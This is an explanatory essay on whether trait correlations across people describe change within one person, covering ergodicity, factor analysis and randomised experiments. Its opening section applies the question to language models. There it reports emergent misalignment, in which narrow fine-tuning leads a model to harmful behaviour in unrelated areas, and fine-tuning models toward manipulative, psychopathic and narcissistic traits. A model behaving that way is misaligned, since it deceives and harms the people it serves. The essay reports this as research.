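# Trait correlations across people and within one person, and what they can tell us about language models

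## What it can mean that traits go together

Personality psychologists describe people by their traits, which are lasting tendencies such as honesty, kindness or sociability. Some traits go together, so people who score high on one tend to score high on another. But even if honest people tend to be kind, it is unclear whether making one person less honest would also make that person less kind. It is also unclear whether the same answer would hold for a language model, a text-producing program whose behaviour its developers can change by further training.

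Researchers ask this about models because fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) on one narrow task sometimes leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. They call this effect emergent misalignment (see Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Some researchers offer human data on clusters of traits as a guide to which other traits will change. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) does this with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

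Studies support the claim about honest people, but the link is fairly weak. Lee and Ashton (2016), in *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100*, examined a 100-item questionnaire that measures six broad traits. One is Honesty-Humility, the tendency to treat others fairly even when one could exploit them. Another is Agreeableness, which in this questionnaire means patience with people even when they treat one unfairly, so it is close to kindness but not the same. Among 2,868 students, the two traits had a correlation of .30, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was .39 when close acquaintances did the rating, and .42 among 100,318 people who answered online. Moshagen, Thielmann and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Analytic Investigations of the HEXACO Personality Inventory(-Revised)*, pooled 549 samples with 316,133 people and found that no other pair of the six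 traits had even a moderate correlation. At a correlation of .30, differences in honesty account for 9% of the variance in patience, so many honest people can still be impatient.

The size of the correlation also depends on who answers. Partway through the online study, newspapers ran articles with headlines about how Machiavellian the reader might be, and linked to the questionnaire. Among the 8,233 people who had answered before the articles appeared, Lee and Ashton found a correlation of only .28. The newcomers were on average less honest and less patient, and they varied more in honesty, so adding them raised the correlation without any individual having to change.

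### Four quantities

"Honesty and kindness go together" can mean at least four things, and an ordinary office has examples of each.

A between-person association is how two variables go together across different people, with each person represented by their typical level. For example, a colleague who admits her mistakes is often also one who stays late to help a new recruit. If we ranked everyone by typical honesty and again by typical kindness, the two rankings would agree somewhat.

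If we followed one of these people, Anna, for a month, we might find that she fibs about a deadline and is short with everyone after a bad night, but is candid and patient after a good one. The within-person association is how her honesty and kindness vary together from one occasion to the next, each measured against her own average rather than against other people.

Over ten years the averages themselves change. Most of the office may grow a little more candid with age, and those who gain the most candour may also gain the most patience. Psychologists call this correlated change. It is still a comparison between people, because the researcher takes each person's gain in candour and gain in patience and correlates the two across the office.

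Then the firm sends Anna on a negotiation course that successfully teaches her to bluff. If the course also makes her less kind, the two traits go together in the sense that deliberately changing one changes the other. We have to measure this kind of effect to find out what else changes when a person is made less honest.

Any of the four could occur without the others. A strict upbringing might make some colleagues both honest and kind for life, even if neither trait varies with the other from day to day in any of them. Poor sleep might make Anna less honest and less kind on the same days, in which case a course in bluffing would not change her kindness. Unlike a correlation, the response to a deliberate change also has a direction. Making Anna less honest might make her less kind even if making her less kind would not make her less honest. The response may also depend on how the change comes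 about, since lying under threat is different from coming to think that lying is fine.

Lulla and colleagues in effect compare two of these quantities. They gave 318 people a 27-item questionnaire on the dark traits, along with measures of empathy, moral judgement, risk-taking and deception, and looked at how the scores correlated across people. They then fine-tuned language models toward the dark traits, on as few as 36 questionnaire items, and report shifts on other measures that closely mirrored the human profiles. The human result is a correlation across people who took the tests once, while the model result is a response to a deliberate change. The match is interesting, but it doesn't show that a person would shift in the same way if their dark traits were deliberately increased, because the study didn't try to change the people's traits.

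The way models are trained gives a reason to expect such a match in them in particular. Resolution's *Thousand-dimensional structure* (Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model learns from text by many different people, in which one fact about a writer helps to predict others. Training to predict the next word rewards the model for learning these associations, whether or not the behaviours "should" be related. An association across people could therefore become part of how one model behaves. This is a hypothesis about training, and the human correlations alone do not establish it.

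### Cronbach's two disciplines

Psychologists have long studied these quantities in separate camps. In *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, an address to the American Psychological Association, Cronbach (1957) divided the field into experimental psychologists, who change conditions and observe the effects, and correlational psychologists, who study existing variation between individuals and groups. Experimenters treated individual differences as error, and correlational psychologists treated differences in treatment the same way. In one set of ratings that Cronbach cited, psychologists' esteem for experimenters had a correlation of −.80 with their esteem for correlational researchers, so those who thought more highly of one group tended to think less of the other.

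Two variables can be related one way across people and the opposite way within one person. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives the example of typing: people who type faster usually make fewer errors because they are better typists, but anyone forced to type faster makes more errors.

Cronbach wanted a united discipline that studied interactions, where the effect of a treatment depends on the person who gets it. One of his examples was an experiment in Vienna in which some children watched a sound film and others read the text of its soundtrack. Average comprehension was about the same in both groups. But scores on a general mental test had an average correlation of .77 with learning from the film and only .30 with learning from the text, so the better format depended on the child. By the time he wrote *Beyond the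 Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Cronbach, 1975), he could describe research on such interactions as flourishing. In Anna's course in bluffing, becoming less honest may affect her kindness differently from that of the man at the next desk, and an experiment that reports only a group average would hide this difference.

### The data box, and what goes into a correlation

Cronbach's division largely leaves out how one person ordinarily varies over time without any treatment. Raymond Cattell, a psychologist who spent much of his career on the statistics of personality, included this variation in his data box, a block of numbers whose three edges are people, variables and occasions. Each cell holds one person's score on one variable on one occasion.

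We can calculate different quantities from the box, depending on which people and occasions we compare. A cross-sectional correlation is the correlation between honesty and kindness across many people on a single occasion. Anna's within-person association is the correlation between her own honesty and kindness over many occasions. The between-person association is the correlation across people after each person's scores have been averaged over the occasions. Correlated change is the correlation across people between the change in honesty and the change in kindness from an early occasion to a late one. The box contains the response to a deliberate change only if somebody intervened between two of the occasions and recorded the intervention.

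The cut with many people on one occasion is the cheapest to collect, and it is also a mixture. To see why, write each score as the person's own mean plus a momentary deviation:

honesty = a + u

kindness = b + v

Here *a* and *b* are the person's long-run averages, and *u* and *v* are how far above or below those averages the person happens to be at the moment of measurement. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their departures from their means. It is positive when high goes with high, and dividing it by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation. Multiplying out the sums gives four terms:

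cov(honesty, kindness) = cov(a, b) + cov(a, v) + cov(u, b) + cov(u, v)

The two middle terms are zero. Anna's deviations average out to nothing around her own mean, by definition, and so do everybody else's, so knowing a person's mean on one trait gives no help in predicting the deviation on the other. This assumes that the researcher catches each person at a moment picked independently of how that person is doing just then. The last term, for the same reason, is simply each person's own covariance over time, averaged over all the people. What remains is:

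cross-sectional covariance = covariance of the person means + average within-person covariance

For example, Anna might average 4 points on both honesty and kindness, and Ben 2. On good days each scores one point higher on both traits, and on bad days one point lower. Anna's possible pairs of scores are then (5, 5) and (3, 3), Ben's are (3, 3) and (1, 1), and the covariance across all four pairs is 2. The difference between Anna and Ben contributes 1, and the good and bad days contribute the other 1. If honesty and kindness instead varied independently within each person, the variation within each person would contribute nothing and the covariance would be 1. A researcher who measures each person only once can estimate the total covariance but can't separate the two contributions.

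For correlations the split involves weights. Hamaker (2023), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, gives an expression in which the weights depend on the intraclass correlation of each trait, which is the share of the variance in repeated measurements that lies between people. With *p* for this share in honesty and *q* for the share in kindness:

cross-sectional r = √(pq) × between-person r + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) × within-person r

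If half the variance of each trait lies between people, both weights are one half. A cross-sectional correlation of .30 could then come from a correlation of .60 between people and zero within them, from .30 at both levels, or from zero between people and .60 within them. The weights need not add up to one. If *p* is .8 and *q* is .2, each weight is .4, so correlations of .50 at both levels produce a cross-sectional correlation of only .40.

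How much this matters for trait questionnaires is open to argument, since people answer many of the items by summarizing how they usually behave. For example, *Personality Traits and Further Training* lists the agreeableness item "is considerate and kind to almost everyone", and a person who answers it has presumably done some averaging already. The momentary part of a questionnaire score is therefore probably smaller than that of a report about the last hour, and the correlation is probably closer to the between-person value. It would therefore be a better measure of how people differ but less informative about what happens within any one person.

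*Observed Correlations between Person-means Depend on Within-person Correlations* (2024) warns that averaging over many occasions doesn't entirely remove the mixture either. With ten unrelated diary entries per person, the covariance of the observed averages still contains a tenth of the average within-person covariance. That average gives more weight to people whose moods swing widely than to steady people, and it can be positive even if the two traits are unrelated in some people. One person's correlation over time would match the correlation across people if everybody followed the same unchanging process. Statisticians call this condition ergodicity, and Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, consider it unlikely for psychological data.

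### Factor analysis and the Big Five

Psychologists rarely stop at one pair of traits. With a hundred adjectives there are 4,950 pairs, and factor analysis is the usual way to boil them down. It starts from the table of correlations and looks for a small number of unobserved variables, the factors, that would reproduce it. In the simplest version there is one factor, and each score has two parts:

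score = loading × factor + a remainder specific to that item

An item's loading is how strongly it goes with the factor. With standardised scores and a single factor, it is the correlation between the two. Suppose "honest" has a loading of .7, "fair" .6 and "modest" .5, and the remainders are unrelated to each other and to the factor. The correlation between any two items is then the product of their loadings: .42 for honest and fair, .35 for honest and modest, and .30 for fair and modest. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. For "honest", .42 × .35 ÷ .30 is .49, and its square root is the loading, .7. The factor is whatever unobserved quantity would account for the correlations, given the assumptions.

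The best-known result is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a proneness to worry and distress) and openness to experience. It came from the lexical approach, in which researchers list a language's familiar personality adjectives, have many people rate themselves or others on them, and factor-analyse the ratings. The six-trait HEXACO model came from the same approach.

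The Big Five and HEXACO models differ on how honesty and kindness are related. According to *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items* (2020), the shared variance among morality, kindness and modesty comes from one broad trait, agreeableness, in the Big Five model and from two in the HEXACO model. It is hard to tell which model is right by comparing scales, because the correlation between two scales depends on which items their makers chose. In Lee and Ashton's principal components analysis (a close relative of factor analysis), 24 of the 25 narrow scales had their highest loading on the component that the HEXACO model assigns them to. The exception was altruism, probably the nearest of the 25 to everyday kindness. As the model predicts, it had loadings in the .30s and .40s on Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Emotionality. So even across people, whether honest people tend to be kind depends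 partly on what one means by kindness.

Whichever model is right, the calculation uses only the correlations. Ratings from many people on one occasion yield factors that describe how those people differ, but that also reflect some of their momentary fluctuations. A year of Anna's daily ratings would also yield factors, which might be the same five, or three, or a set that nobody else shares.

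## The case that population results do not describe individuals

The psychologist Peter Molenaar would not have expected Anna's factors to match the population's. In *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004), he argued that results about differences between people apply to one person's changes over time only under very strict conditions, which real psychological processes hardly ever meet ("idiographic" research studies one individual at a time). Hamaker and Schuurman quote his conclusion that psychology lacks "the scientific study of the individual". Cattell and others had raised similar doubts decades earlier, but according to *When Average Isn't Good Enough* (2024), Molenaar appears to have been the first to connect them to ergodicity, a concept from physics.

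### The ergodic theorem

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* (2021) explains ergodicity with a spreadsheet in which the rows are 100 people and the columns are 100 occasions. If the cells contain honesty scores, the average of one column is the average honesty of many people on one day, and the average of one row is one person's average honesty over many days. In an ergodic process, the two averages are the same, apart from chance variation that shrinks as the spreadsheet grows.

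The mathematician George Birkhoff proved the relevant theorem in 1931. In a process whose statistics don't change over time, each person's average settles on some value as the days accumulate. If the process is also ergodic, it settles on the population average for practically everyone:

(1/T) × [f(xᵢ(1)) + f(xᵢ(2)) + … + f(xᵢ(T))] → E[f(x)] as T grows

Here *xᵢ(t)* is person *i*'s score on day *t*, *T* is the number of days, and *E[f(x)]* is the average over the whole population on any one day. The letter *f* is any function of the scores with a finite average. If *f* leaves the score unchanged, the formula is about means. If *x* contains both honesty and kindness, and *f* multiplies their deviations from their means, the formula is about their covariance. The match between one person and the population therefore extends to correlations and to any factors calculated from them.

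Ergodicity is a strong condition. If smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked today, everyone would be a smoker for 20% of their life. Borsboom and Haslbeck compare the people in an ergodic population to the particles of a gas, which are interchangeable except for their position and motion.

Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives two conditions for ergodicity when scores follow a normal distribution. The first, stationarity, requires a person's mean, variance and covariances to stay constant, with no trends or cycles. Today's score may still depend on yesterday's, as long as that dependence doesn't change over time. The second, homogeneity, requires every person to follow exactly the same process.

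Development violates stationarity because a person's average changes as they learn or grow up. Suppose every teenager gains a point of honesty and a point of patience each year from 13 to 18, but among teenagers of the same age, the two traits are unrelated. Testing a group of 15-year-olds once would then show no correlation. But within each teenager, the two traits are strongly correlated over the five years because they rise together.

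Molenaar lists learning, habituation and adaptation as further processes that involve growth or decline, and concludes that central psychological processes are almost always non-stationary. But whether a process is stationary depends on how long we observe it. Hamaker and Schuurman point out that some processes are roughly stationary over a limited period, and a month of Anna's diary may well show no trend. The objection is therefore much stronger for studies of childhood than for studies of a few weeks of adult life.

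Stable differences between people violate homogeneity even over a short period. Suppose Anna averages 4 on honesty and Ben averages 2. A population with equal numbers of people like each of them averages 3, but with more days of data, Anna's average converges to 4 and Ben's to 2.

Differences like these can change the sign of an association. In an invented example from Hamaker and Schuurman, everyone who keeps a diary is less anxious after a drink, and by the same amount. But on any one evening, the people who have drunk more are more anxious, because people who drink more on average are also more anxious on average. People can also differ in how they respond. Hamaker and Schuurman, drawing on a study by Schmitz and Skinner, describe some schoolchildren who try harder after they feel in control of their work and others who ease off. An intervention to increase their sense of control could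 therefore raise effort in some children and lower it in others.

### A correlation that describes nobody

A cross-sectional correlation may not describe any individual, even when everyone has the same averages. Suppose honesty and kindness each have the same mean and a variance of 1 in every person, but their within-person correlation is +.8 in half of the population and −.2 in the other half. People in the first half are much kinder on their more honest days. People in the second half are slightly kinder on their less honest days, perhaps because they tell white lies to spare others' feelings.

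Since all the means are equal, only the average within-person covariance contributes to the cross-sectional covariance:

½ × .8 + ½ × (−.2) = .3

With variances of 1, the correlation is also .3, but nobody has a within-person correlation anywhere near this. If we used the .3 correlation to predict someone's kindness on a day when their honesty was one point above their average, we would predict kindness .3 points above average. The right prediction is .8 points above for half the people and .2 points below for the other half.

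The cross-sectional correlation would be .3 if everyone had a within-person correlation of .3, but also if half the people had a within-person correlation of +1 and the other half had one of −.4. However many people we measured once each, we could not tell these two populations apart from the correlation alone.

Real correlations could conceal the same kind of mixture. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) describes an argument by the psychologist Richters about a correlation of .34 between marital discord and antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually assume that a single explanation of such a correlation holds for everyone, and they try to find it. Richters thinks it more likely that discord leads to antisocial behaviour in some cases, that antisocial behaviour reduces discord in others, and that in still others neither affects the other.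 He adds that mixing such cases can produce a correlation of .34 even if discord doesn't cause antisocial behaviour in anyone. Richters is describing a possibility, and testing it would take data on individual families.

### How different factor structures can produce one good fit

Factor models require even stricter homogeneity. Everyone must have the same number of factors, the same loadings, the same error variances and the same correlations between factors. A single model may fit well even if people differ greatly in these respects, so researchers can't rely on a bad fit to alert them.

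In 2003 Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade simulated people whose factor patterns differed greatly from person to person, then ran an ordinary factor analysis across them. The analysis did not detect the differences, and it could still produce a set of factors that looked meaningful.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each person has four daily ratings: honest, fair, kind and patient. In a third of the population, honest and fair have a within-person correlation of .9, as do kind and patient, but the two pairs are unrelated to each other. In another third, the pairs are honest with kind and fair with patient. In the remaining third, they are honest with patient and fair with kind. Everyone therefore has two unrelated factors, but which traits make up each factor depends on the person.

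Now suppose that all the means and variances are equal and that we measure each person once. Each pair of ratings correlates at .9 in one third of the people and at zero in the rest, so across people all six correlations are .3. A single factor with a loading of about .55 on each rating reproduces them all, because .55 × .55 is about .3. We would conclude that there is one general factor of good character, even though nobody has such a factor.

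A test of fit can't reveal the mistake because it compares the correlations in the data with those the model implies, and here the two agree. Adding more people would only make the agreement closer. The mixture does affect the data in other ways, such as producing too many extreme scores on some combinations of ratings, but a standard factor analysis doesn't use this information. Kelderman and Molenaar (2007) examined the case where people differ in their loadings and found that the usual likelihood-ratio test of fit has little power to detect these differences. We could easily detect them by measuring the same people many times and analysing each person separately.

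The case relies on the three groups being equally large. If one were much larger, its pairs would have higher correlations than the others and a single factor would no longer fit perfectly. Neither this case nor the simulations can show how much real people differ, so the argument needs evidence from actual individuals. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell (2009) report finding two, three or four factors in repeated Big Five ratings, depending on the person.

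Loadings can also differ when the underlying factor is the same. Molenaar gives the example of several aircraft tracked by an array of radar stations. In the statistical model, each aircraft is a factor, and its reflected signal at each station is a loading. The loadings change constantly as the aircraft move, but each remains the same aircraft. He uses this to argue that a factor can keep its meaning while its loadings change over time. If the same holds across people, then Anna and Ben could have the same trait even if they expressed it in different behaviour. Their loadings would break the homogeneity condition, but that wouldn't settle whether they share the trait.

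### A strong claim and a weak claim

One claim is that a result about a population doesn't transfer to an individual without further evidence. A stronger claim, easily confused with the first, is that the result provides no information about individuals.

Molenaar often makes the strong claim, writing that when either condition fails, there is "no lawful relation" between the structure of differences across people and the structure of change within them. Molenaar and Campbell similarly hold that analyses across people provide no information about the individual, except in the rare cases where the conditions are met. *Statistics is not measurement* (2025) still makes the strong claim, calling variation between individuals "uninformative" about variation within them.

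Taken literally, this claim goes too far. The equation for the cross-sectional covariance is a lawful relation between the two levels, and it holds even when people differ. If everyone in the population with a correlation of .3 has the same means and variances, the within-person correlations must average .3. Since none of them can be above 1, at least 30% of people must have a positive one, which gives us a little information about Anna.

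But we needed to know that the means were equal, and measuring each person once can't establish this. If the means differ, the two traits could be unrelated within every person. So Molenaar is right if he means only the weak claim, that no rule lets us derive a particular person's correlations from the population's.

The strong claim also has a logical gap. Ergodicity guarantees that every statistic will match across the two levels, but a particular statistic may match without it, so a particular inference may not require ergodicity. Borsboom and Haslbeck accept that direct statistical inference from one level to the other is generally impossible, but they think patterns across people can help rule out theories about what happens inside a person. They point out that much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer comes from such patterns.

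### How much it proves that people have different averages

Ergodicity fails if any two people differ in their long-run means. This would not surprise personality psychologists, who study lasting differences between people. If ergodicity failed only in this way, "personality is not ergodic" would mean little more than that people differ in lasting ways.

The failure can also be too small to matter. Suppose that only 1% of the variance in honesty and in kindness lies between people, that the within-person correlation is .3 for everyone, and that the correlation between people's averages is −1, the most misleading value possible. By Hamaker's formula, the cross-sectional correlation is then:

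.01 × (−1) + .99 × .3 = .287

The process is not ergodic, but a researcher who assumed it was would be wrong by about .01. If half of the variance lay between people, the same two correlations would give −.35, and the researcher would get even the direction wrong. "Not ergodic" describes both cases, so we have to know the size of the differences to tell which one we are in.

Differences in means are also the easiest kind to deal with. In the example of drinking and anxiety, we could measure people repeatedly and subtract each person's own average from their scores. The remaining scores would follow the same pattern in everyone, so a study of one person would describe the others. But this wouldn't help in the population where half the people have a correlation of +.8 and half −.2, because their means are already equal and subtracting them leaves the correlations unchanged. Differences in correlations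 are the more serious problem for the question about honesty and kindness, because no single answer is true of everyone.

So we can learn from the theorem that an inference lacks a guarantee, but not how wrong the inference is likely to be. To estimate that, we need repeated measurements of many people, such as those that Fisher and colleagues compared in six samples in 2018. From this and later work, Hamaker and Schuurman conclude that some people may be similar some of the time, but that individuals differ at least to some extent.

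### How often researchers assume ergodicity

Many psychologists write as if a result about a group applied to its members, though few would say that people are as interchangeable as gas particles. Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*, looked for this in a year of articles from three highly cited journals in clinical, educational and cognitive psychology. They found the ergodic fallacy, their term for assuming ergodicity without checking, in the vast majority of the papers. It was most common in cognitive psychology. They had predicted this because cognitive psychologists tend to make claims about mechanisms that everyone shares, while clinical and educational researchers are more interested in whether an intervention works.

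A count like this depends on how one reads a sentence. "Sleep improves memory" might be a claim about everyone or shorthand for a difference between two group averages. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) surveyed researchers and laypeople, and most took claims based on group-level effects to be about most participants in a study. Most also thought such claims should be true of most participants if they are to support a general theory about how a person works. So even if an author only meant the average, many readers will form a belief about individuals.

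Studies that follow people over time don't necessarily avoid the problem. Lundh reports that Richters examined 39 longitudinal studies from eleven leading psychology journals. All of them began with questions about individual people, switched without comment to statistics about the whole sample, and returned to individuals when discussing the results. Researchers who follow people for years collect the data needed to study how each person changes, but they may still analyse only the differences between people.

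These surveys show that the assumption is common. They don't show how often it led to a false conclusion, because an author can be right about individuals without having checked. Speelman and colleagues were mainly concerned with inferences from group averages. A treatment that helps on average may fail to help many of the people who receive it. Assuming that it helps each of them is a different error from assuming that a correlation across people holds within one person.

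Twenty years after the manifesto, *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) restated the case for researchers who study the developing brain. It uses real data from earlier studies to show the consequences of ergodicity. It then uses simulations and mathematical results to show that processes within people can be independent of differences between people. The equation for the cross-sectional covariance allows the same independence, so if the two levels agree in some population, something beyond the equation must explain why.

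Molenaar still wants psychology to seek general laws, but he would have researchers first model each person's changes over time and then look for what the models have in common. *On the necessity to use person-specific data analysis approaches in psychology* presents a method for finding a valid common model even when the separate analyses give different results for different people. Hamaker and Schuurman similarly argue that if a general law has to hold for every member of a population, we can establish it by studying people one at a time, whereas a correlation across people could be the same whether the law held for all of them or for none.

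## The case that group data can still inform about individuals

Studying people one at a time is slow, and it doesn't work for events like developing lung cancer, which can't be observed many times in the same person. Several psychologists therefore accept the theorem on ergodicity but deny that it makes group data useless for understanding individuals.

### Conditional equivalence

In 2018 Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings generalise to individuals only if the processes being studied are ergodic. Adolf and Fried disagreed in a 2019 letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, arguing that group findings can also generalise when the processes are not ergodic.

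*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* points out that taller people tend to be heavier, and that a child who gets taller usually gets heavier too. Growth isn't stationary, so it fails Molenaar's conditions, but anyone who guessed from a survey of heights and weights that a growing child would gain weight would still be right. We know that guess is safe only because we know how children grow, which the survey alone couldn't show.

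Adolf and Fried treat ergodicity as one end of a continuum. Further along the continuum, the between-person and within-person levels agree only after we account for certain differences between people or changes over time. They take this idea, conditional equivalence, from Voelkle, Brose and colleagues' *Toward a Unified Framework for the Study of Between-Person and Within-Person Structures* (2014).

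A researcher can list the ways people differ and the ways each person changes, then remove them, for instance by subtracting each person's average and any steady trend, or by including them in a statistical model. If what remains follows the same unchanging process in everyone, we can use group data to draw conclusions about individuals, and the reverse, but only about what remains.

Suppose Carla is candid but curt, with averages of 6 for honesty and 2 for kindness. Dev is kind but evasive, with averages of 2 and 6. On a good day each scores a point higher on both traits, and on a bad day a point lower. Carla's pairs of scores are then (7, 3) and (5, 1), and Dev's are (3, 7) and (1, 5). The correlation across the four pairs is −.6, so a researcher who measured many such people once each would think that honesty and kindness conflict. After we subtract each person's averages, Carla and Dev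 have the same two pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The correlation across the group is now +1, the same as within Carla and within Dev. It describes how both traits change between good and bad days, but not why Carla is more candid than Dev.

Now suppose Dev is kinder on his less honest days, because he tells more white lies. His remaining scores are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Subtracting the averages leaves a correlation of +1 in Carla, −1 in Dev, and zero across a group with equal numbers of people like each of them. For the group correlation to match each person's again, we would have to sort people by whether they lie to be kind and analyse each type separately. This works if a few types cover everyone, but if every person needs their own type, conditioning amounts to studying people one at a time, as Molenaar originally recommended. Adolf and Fried accept that the number of differences to account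 for, and whether the resulting inferences are still meaningful, will depend on the phenomenon, the population and the time span.

Changes over time can cause a similar problem. Someone might become more candid and less patient as each day wears on, yet be more candid and more patient on days that follow a good night's sleep. A researcher who combined changes within a day with differences between days would misdescribe both patterns.

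With real data, it can be hard to find the right list of factors to account for. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, people did a set of cognitive tasks as part of their daily routine for about half a year. The way their scores rose and fell together differed from person to person, and the researchers thought explaining this might take highly complex, individualised models. One reason the within-person and between-person patterns differ is that differences between people accumulate over a lifetime of schooling and practice, while daily ups and downs reflect short-term influences. The researchers expected the two levels to match only after accounting for every factor that affects them differently. For moods, Brose and colleagues described the gap between the levels as a matter of degree.

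Medaglia, Jeronimus and Fisher replied to Adolf and Fried in *Conditional equivalence and imperatives for person-level science*. As the title suggests, they addressed conditional equivalence but still argued for research on individuals. Wanting both makes practical sense, because researchers need repeated measurements of each person to find out whether the conditioning has worked.

### What a randomised experiment can show

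Random assignment accounts for differences between people without researchers having to list them. Adolf and Fried describe it as a way to achieve conditional equivalence by design.

Imagine that the firm with the negotiation course has 1,000 employees. It tosses a coin for each to decide who attends, then measures everyone's kindness once afterwards. Every employee has two possible scores, one with the course and one without it, and the effect on that employee is the difference:

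effect on person *i* = kindnessᵢ(course) − kindnessᵢ(no course)

We only ever see one of the two scores. But the coin toss makes the two groups alike on average in upbringing, sleep and everything else, so those who stayed away show roughly how the others would have scored without the course. It follows that:

mean with the course − mean without it ≈ average of the individual effects

The calculation estimates an average of changes within people by comparing different people, without using a diary or any other record over time.

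However, very different effects on individuals can produce the same average. Suppose the course lowers mean kindness by 1 point on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone may have lost 1 point. But the mean would also fall by 1 point if 60% of people lost 3 points and 40% gained 2, because .6 × (−3) + .4 × 2 = −1, or if 20% lost 5 points and the rest didn't change. And if the course made half the staff 2 points kinder and the other half 2 points less kind, the average effect would be zero, even though learning to bluff had changed every employee's kindness.

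McManus and colleagues give a real example of an average that describes almost nobody. A crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox was accurate, but only one person guessed the correct weight, 1,197 pounds.

Even so, Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that the average limits what can have happened to individuals. On a scale from 1 to 7, nobody can lose more than 6 points, so an average loss of 1 means that at least one employee in six became less kind. The spread of the scores is another clue, though an unreliable one. Effects that vary from person to person often increase the spread, but it can stay the same if the kindest people become less kind and the least kind become kinder.

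The same reasoning applies to psychotherapy. Lundh (2025), in *Book review*, cites a meta-analysis of 409 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, in which 42% of patients responded with therapy and 19% responded in the control groups. If we treat these figures as the results of one large trial, between 23% and 42% of patients responded because of the therapy. The figure is 23% if everyone who would have responded without therapy also responded with it, and 42% if none of them did. The therapy may therefore have held back anywhere from none to 19% of patients. We can't tell from these percentages which patients it helped or held back.

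Experiments have other limits. The effect of the course may wear off by spring, which is why Adolf and Fried add that the inference assumes stability over time. The experiment also tests only this particular course. If the staff become less honest and less kind, the course may have changed each trait separately, for instance by making colleagues see one another as rivals. We also wouldn't learn whether the two traits vary together from day to day. Where an experiment is impossible, researchers can sometimes draw causal conclusions from correlations by adding assumptions, which Rohrer and Murayama have examined for data on people followed over time.

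### Testing theories instead of transferring statistics

Borsboom and Haslbeck use group data to test theories about what happens inside people. Such a theory often also implies a pattern across people, and if that pattern isn't there, the theory is wrong or incomplete. Several theories may fit the same group data, so this inference is weaker than estimating Anna's own correlation.

We can still learn about individuals from group data, as the example of smoking shows. Lung cancer may develop only once in a person's life, over many years, so we can't correlate one person's smoking with their cancer across repeated occasions. But we can test a theory about what smoke does to the body by comparing groups. If smoke did nothing, smokers and non-smokers who were otherwise alike would get lung cancer at the same rate, and they don't. This comparison depends on the groups being alike in other respects,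 and it can't identify which smokers would have stayed healthy if they had never smoked.

It is harder to work out what a theory with many moving parts implies. Borsboom and Haslbeck therefore want psychologists to write their theories as mathematical or computer models and simulate the results. Their worked example is a model of panic disorder by Robinaugh and colleagues, which has three feedback loops:

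- Bodily arousal, such as a racing heart, can make a person feel threatened, and feeling threatened raises arousal further. The loop is stronger in people who believe that arousal is dangerous, and it can escalate into a panic attack. The body's own regulation eventually brings arousal down.
- A person who feels threatened may flee, which reduces the feeling of threat. People who doubt that they can cope without fleeing do so sooner.
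- Over days and weeks, people learn from their attacks. Someone who stays put may learn that arousal is harmless. Someone who flees is likely to conclude that fleeing prevented a disaster, and becomes more afraid of the next attack.

Borsboom and Haslbeck simulated four weeks in the lives of 500 people who held these beliefs to different degrees, with starting values chosen so that about 20% developed panic disorder. For one simulated person, they estimated how well perceived threat predicted arousal a minute later. Across all 500, they calculated how symptoms in the final week were related, as one might with survey data. They found that people in whom threat more strongly predicted arousal tended to have worse symptoms. Researchers could check each of these results against real data, provided they matched the timing. For example, if real participants report every two hours, researchers must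 thin the simulated records to the same interval.

Group data have already changed this model. In simulations of an earlier version, panic attacks always came with persistent worry and avoidance. But a large epidemiological survey included people who had occasional panic attacks and no further symptoms, so the modellers added the beliefs about coping without escape.

The survey could refute a claim about individuals because the claim was about all of them. If a model implies that nobody has panic attacks without the other symptoms, a few clear exceptions are enough to show that the model is missing something, but not what. Beliefs about escape were one possible addition, and another might have fitted the survey equally well. Borsboom and Haslbeck expect that repeated measurements of individuals would generally rule out more theories than group data do when the system changes over time.

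Group data can also rule out some theories about honesty and kindness. If the two were a single disposition, their correlation across people would be close to 1, apart from measurement error. The correlations of .30 to .42 between honesty and patience are too low to fit that theory.

### Whether research on differences is psychology

James Lamiell, a psychologist at Georgetown University, goes further than most critics of group data. According to Lundh, his doubts began when he was teaching students that even the best trait measures correlate only about .30 with behaviour that expresses the trait, and so account for 9% of the variance. The students asked whether this meant that 9% of people were consistent, or that people were consistent 9% of the time. It meant neither, and Lamiell came to think that no explanation of the correlation could answer a question about individuals.

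Lamiell now calls research on populations "psycho-demography". In *Further Critical Reflections on the Notion of a “Population Psychology”* (2024), he grants that it can guide public policy and suggest topics for psychologists to study, but he regards its results, including those of group experiments, as "knowledge of no one". In an earlier reply to him, *Adoption of population-level statistical methods did transform psychological science*, Proctor and Xiong (2018) argued that group experiments have taught psychologists a good deal about how individuals process information.

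Lundh would keep population research within psychology, as one branch beside the study of persons and the study of mechanisms. He compares it to population genetics, which is central to evolutionary biology. Lamiell rejects the comparison, arguing that knowing blue eyes are more common in one country than another isn't knowledge of the genetics of eye colour. In *Opening Pandora’s Box*, Nilsson (2024) doubts that there is a clear border between population research and the study of persons, because studies focus on the person to varying degrees.

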